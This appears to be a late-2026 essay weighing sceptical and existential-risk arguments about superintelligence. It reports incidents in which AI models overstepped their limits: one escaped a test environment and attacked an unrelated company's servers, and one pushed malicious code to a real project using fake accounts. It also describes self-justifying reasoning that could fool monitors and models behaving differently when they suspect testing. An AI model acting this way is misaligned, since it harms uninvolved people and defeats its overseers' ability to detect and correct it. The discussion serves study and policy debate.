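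In neither book does the second premise depend on a particular year. Bostrom worried more about the step from human level to far beyond it, because a system that made that step within days or months would leave no time to correct mistakes.

For the third premise, Bostrom offers the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. He adds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. The paperclip maker would therefore have a reason to disempower people even if it had no hostility towards them.

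Yudkowsky and Soares explain how such a goal might arise by accident. Developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its goals by hand, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Similarly, people evolved a liking for sweetness because sweet food contained energy, and later invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

The fourth premise relies on the advantage of much greater intelligence. A chess beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict which moves will beat them, but can safely predict that they will lose. Applying this to superintelligence assumes that intelligence decides real conflicts as it decides chess games. Mukunda gives reason to doubt this by pointing out that a superintelligence would still need factories, experiments and time, though it might be able to persuade or pay people to provide them.

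Only the second premise depends mainly on what current systems understand, because the forecasts extrapolate from those systems. Even if LLMs understood nothing, brains would still show that thinking machines are possible, and somebody might build one by another method. The third and fourth premises are about a finished superintelligence, though current models offer some evidence about the third because they show how well today's training produces the behaviour developers want.

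Proof that superintelligence is 30 years further away than forecasters think would be good news, but it wouldn't show that superintelligence will be safe when it arrives.

### Newport: nobody knows how to build it

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered them the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create a superintelligence, that nobody knows whether anyone can, and that if possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He regards recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, which lets them avoid discussing technical details.

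Newport mostly attacks the second premise. He may well be right that important innovations are missing, and most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2025 doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough. But he offers little evidence for his conclusion that the companies can't make those innovations. His remark that nobody knows how to build such machines has the same weakness as Hattiangadi's argument, since developers didn't know how to specify most of what LLMs can now do. The age of the self-improvement idea is also weak evidence against it, since people talked about flying machines for centuries before anyone built one.

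His other claim doesn't depend on the first. He argues that companies cause harm by chasing superintelligence, even if they never reach it, because people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever care less about damage along the way. His example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how an unreleased model got out of its supposedly closed environment during a hacking test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an unrelated AI company, apparently to find the test's answers.

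In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport says that the model did what OpenAI had designed such systems to do, and blames the company's sloppiness. Alan Woodward, an outside expert interviewed by Scientific American, also rejected the idea that the system had run amok. Newport compares the experiment to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on like this.

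Someone who holds the existential-risk view can accept nearly all of Newport's account of the incident. A company that is careless with a hacking test could be just as careless with a more powerful system, so anyone who rejects Newport's claim about what the companies can build has no reason to be reassured by his account.

### Bender and Gebru: the wrong culprit

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender object to the way people talk about superintelligence. In their article questioning the summer's mathematical results, they argue that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from a company to its product.

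Bender thinks the vocabulary has been misleading from the start. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1950s grant proposal, and she says it was a marketing term even then. It tied together the problems they wanted to work on, appealed to their funder and set them apart from cybernetics, a rival field. She adds that scientists who speak of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with robots from fiction.

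This is a good argument about responsibility. It also gives people a reason to discount a company's warnings about its own products, since calling a product dangerously powerful can make it more attractive to buyers. But it doesn't show that any of the four premises is false, because companies can profit from exaggerating a real danger. It also applies poorly to some of the people who give the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares sell no models and want to shut down the companies' main project. Gebru and Bender list an Anthropic engineer's resignation among their hyped events, but he was unlikely to be promoting the company's products when he quit and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with everyone's fate.

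### Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani: institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes today's AI, makes a prediction and offers a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor treat developing AI methods, building products that use them and people's adoption of those products as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect AI to become much more advanced than it was in 2025, but they think people and organisations will stay in control and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs.

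This position conflicts most directly with the fourth premise, because it holds that control depends on how people arrange their institutions as well as on how clever the machines are. In their newer essay with Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks. They say the same of some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities because they too assume that a superintelligence would remove every bottleneck.

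Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They think the useful work begins with asking whether regulators can make testing faster without making it less safe.

The bottlenecks are real, but they would slow some systems more than others. Clinical trials slow a company that wants to sell a drug legally, but they would not slow an AI that ignored the law, which is the case that worries Bostrom. Few outside institutions can delay an AI company's use of AI in its own research, so the self-improvement loop could run faster than the rest of the economy. Kapoor and colleagues take that loop seriously and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

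AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the original essay on six points. Among other things, it disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk through control without making sure that AI systems have the right goals.

Some of the disagreement is about which outcomes to discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. People who hold the existential-risk view are worried about the worst possible outcomes. A person could agree with "AI as Normal Technology" about what will most likely happen and still think there is a one-in-ten chance of something far worse.

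### Would a superintelligence know what people mean?

The paperclip story strikes some sceptics as silly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes fun of an AI that is brilliant enough to remake the world, yet so foolish that it wrecks everything by misunderstanding an instruction. Mitchell makes a deeper version of the point in her 2021 paper. In people, she argues, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and nobody has shown that a machine could have superhuman general intelligence without the rest. As an argument about safety:

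1. A superintelligence would understand what people mean by their instructions.
2. A system that understands what people mean will do what they mean.

Conclusion: a superintelligence would not cause a disaster by pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

The first step is close to true by definition. The second doesn't follow from it, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it. A con artist, for example, understands his victims very well. Yudkowsky's own example, which a commenter on Astral Codex Ten repeats, is that evolution shaped people to have as many descendants as possible. People now know this, but very few men donate to as many sperm banks as they can.

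Pinker separates intelligence from wanting to argue that a clever machine needn't crave power, as people sometimes do. That's correct, but the same distinction means the machine needn't be kind either. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require a craving for power, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

Mitchell's version is harder to answer, because she doubts that a mind can understand people without sharing human concerns. If she is right, an AI with alien goals would never become superintelligent. The con artist counts against this view, though he shares many human concerns with his victims. Current LLMs also count against it, because they usually work out what a user means, even from a badly worded request, although Mitchell says they don't care about anything.

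Judging by current models, Pinker and Mitchell are right that a superintelligence is unlikely to destroy the world by taking an instruction too literally. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a different danger, a system that understands its makers perfectly but pursues something other than what they want.

The existential-risk view's analogy between evolution and AI training has a weakness. Evolution had no intentions and could not examine its products, whereas developers can test a model, find where it goes wrong and retrain it. Experiments are needed to determine whether testing and retraining are enough to make a model act on what it can say about people's wishes.

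### A test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally encountered this question in July 2026 through a hacking exercise. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network built for the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

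In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

AISI then investigated whether the model had simply failed to realise that its target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the record of the worst run up to just before the attack. They added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

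With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 wrote in most samples that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every sample. It usually stopped only when the team also added a section with an instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

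The model's written reasoning partly explains this. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for it. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

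### Two readings of the test

Someone who holds the existential-risk view would see this episode as an example of the gap between knowing what is right and wanting to do it, in a system far short of superintelligence. Mythos 5 could say that the attack was wrong, but this had little effect on what it did. Constantin reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) that Anthropic itself called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. The biased reasoning also makes supervision harder, because a program that monitors the model's reasoning for bad intentions may find only a sincere-looking statement that no real people are involved.

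A sceptic can point to the test's design. Constantin reports that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, so the model could hardly succeed within the rules. AISI had also left the internet connected. According to The Record, the institute said that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree" and urged "caution and nuance", though it also said it had not expected anything so severe. On this reading, engineers gave a hacking tool an impossible hacking task and internet access, which is similar to what Newport says of OpenAI.

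The two readings are compatible, and both are partly right. The open door explains how the model could reach a real project, but not why it attacked in the later simulations despite having so much evidence that the target was a real person.

Whether newer models are safer is difficult to tell. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver a malicious program to an outside target. These are the results for six of the eight models:

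| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's later models look much better behaved, but they also suspected far more often that they were taking an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. Astra's figure is also uncertain, because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fake, so it might act differently with a real target. All of these results come from hacking exercises and may not apply to other work.

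### Does danger require understanding?

Something can be dangerous without understanding anything, as the smallpox virus was when it killed hundreds of millions of people. The UK test suggests that poor understanding can also make an AI more dangerous. If Mythos 5 had correctly judged who its targets were, and acted on that judgement, nobody outside the exercise would have been involved. The unevenness that Mitchell describes is therefore a reason to worry about accidents. A system that is very good at finding security holes but unreliable at recognising whose computer it is attacking is more dangerous than one that is mediocre at both.

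Some dangers still depend on understanding. Smallpox spread by copying itself, but people eventually eradicated it because it couldn't plan a response. An AI that set out to disempower humanity would have to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it, and adapt whenever something went wrong. Distorted internal models, low reliability and weak judgement would all get in its way, as they would in a long research project, and the attack in the UK test failed.

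Shallow understanding therefore limits how large a disaster an AI system could cause deliberately, but it does much less to prevent accidents or misuse by people. Sceptics who infer from AI's odd mistakes that it is harmless are wrong. It is also wrong to treat the UK test as a small-scale version of human extinction, because going from one failed attack to defeating humanity would require abilities that forecasters disagree about when AI will gain.

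### Speed and scale, or direction?

In November 2026 Williams tried to state what a reasonable sceptic should still dispute. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each of the three parts includes a claim about the direction of change and another about its speed and scale.

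Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and it is an extraordinary claim that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen in the next few years. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than believers expect. They don't show that AI is heading towards a different outcome. He also knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so he thinks sceptics must accept that they could be wrong, and societies should give that possibility a lot of weight.

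His starting principle is compatible with that concession. Suppose a sceptic at first gives the perspective a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and then decides that the evidence of 2026 was ten times as likely if the perspective is true as if it is false. The odds become 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. The sceptic still thinks the perspective is probably false, but a 9% chance is far too large to ignore.

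Some sceptics dispute more than speed and scale. Newport doubts that superintelligence is possible, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual idea of it incoherent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to greatly exceed people at many tasks and remain worse at some, which is a claim about where AI will end up. Williams can reply that these aren't the best sceptical arguments. That seems fair in Newport's case, since he gives little reason for his doubt. The other two arguments are more serious, although a very powerful AI with a few weaknesses could still be dangerous.

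Getting the direction right also matters less than Williams suggests if the speed is badly wrong. Somebody who predicted in 1900 that people would walk on the Moon by 1910 was right about the direction, but a government that acted on the prediction would have wasted money. With superintelligence, speed also affects the danger, because people can learn from many small accidents like the one in July if AI improves over 40 years, but may not have time to if it improves over two.

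### What a later date does to the risk

Some invented numbers show how a disagreement about timing affects the estimated risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The risk from early superintelligence is then

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

A sceptic who puts the chance of early arrival at 10%, and agrees about everything else, gets

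0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

The sceptic puts the risk at 2%, a fifth of the existential-risk estimate. That is still not small, since a 2% chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would amount to 160 million expected deaths.

The gap narrows when the estimates include superintelligence that arrives after the ten years. Suppose the forecaster gives this later arrival a 40% chance, the sceptic gives it 70%, and both think the extra time to prepare would halve the danger to 10%. The forecaster's total is then 10% + 4% = 14%, and the sceptic's is 2% + 7% = 9%. Most of the sceptic's total comes from later arrival, which leaves more time to deal with the danger.

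The second number in each product is also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably put it well below 20%, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put it close to 100%. Someone who accepted the sceptic's 10% for early arrival but agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster was 95% likely would get 9.5%, almost the same as the forecaster's result.

Nobody can currently measure that second number. Idle Words contrasts this with the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no comparably good theory of what a superintelligence would do.

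### What each side wants governments to do

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops anyone from developing superintelligence. Others who share their fears start with measures that have fewer drawbacks. In *The Three AI Pills* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several that he thinks anyone who takes AI seriously should support, even if they don't expect superintelligence. They include research on alignment, transparency, legal liability, audits, safety tests of the models that companies use internally, and enforcement of export controls. He also wants governments to prepare now so that they can slow the most advanced development if they need to. He says those who expect superintelligence soon will want to go further and accept measures with real drawbacks.

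Sceptics have their own reasons to support several items on this list. Newport wants outside intervention because he thinks the leading companies can't reform themselves. He wants them to follow ordinary research safety rules and build useful products, and he says he doesn't want to abandon AI research or let China take the lead. If companies hide behind their products to avoid responsibility, as Gebru and Bender argue, liability would return that responsibility to the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy, and tests and disclosure serve that aim.

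The two views disagree mainly about drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a rule that allowed only a few approved companies to build advanced AI would give those companies enormous power, and inequality is one of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor expect from normal technologies. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from accidents and attacks. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and treat alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio.

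Resilience is useful in either future, up to a point. Better-protected software would limit the damage from a careless company, a criminal or a model like Mythos 5. It would help less against a system that could find new weaknesses faster than people could repair them, which is why the AI Futures Project doesn't think control without alignment is enough.

The invented risk figures can explain this pattern of agreement. Suppose a policy would halve the risk from early superintelligence. It would remove 5 percentage points of risk by the forecaster's estimate and 1 by the sceptic's. If the policy is a small enough burden that people would accept it to remove even half a point, both support it. If it is as burdensome as a halt to advanced AI, and people would accept it only to remove 3 points or more, the forecaster supports it and the sceptic doesn't. They can share the same values and view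 of the danger and still disagree about a halt because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

A policy that takes effect only when certain evidence appears could narrow this disagreement. For example, governments might agree in advance to slow development if independent evaluators found that AI could run a leading company's research without people. A sceptic who expects that to take decades would give up little by agreeing, and a forecaster who expects it in 2027 would get a safeguard in time. The policy would work only if the evaluators could see the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment show that companies may not want to publish it.
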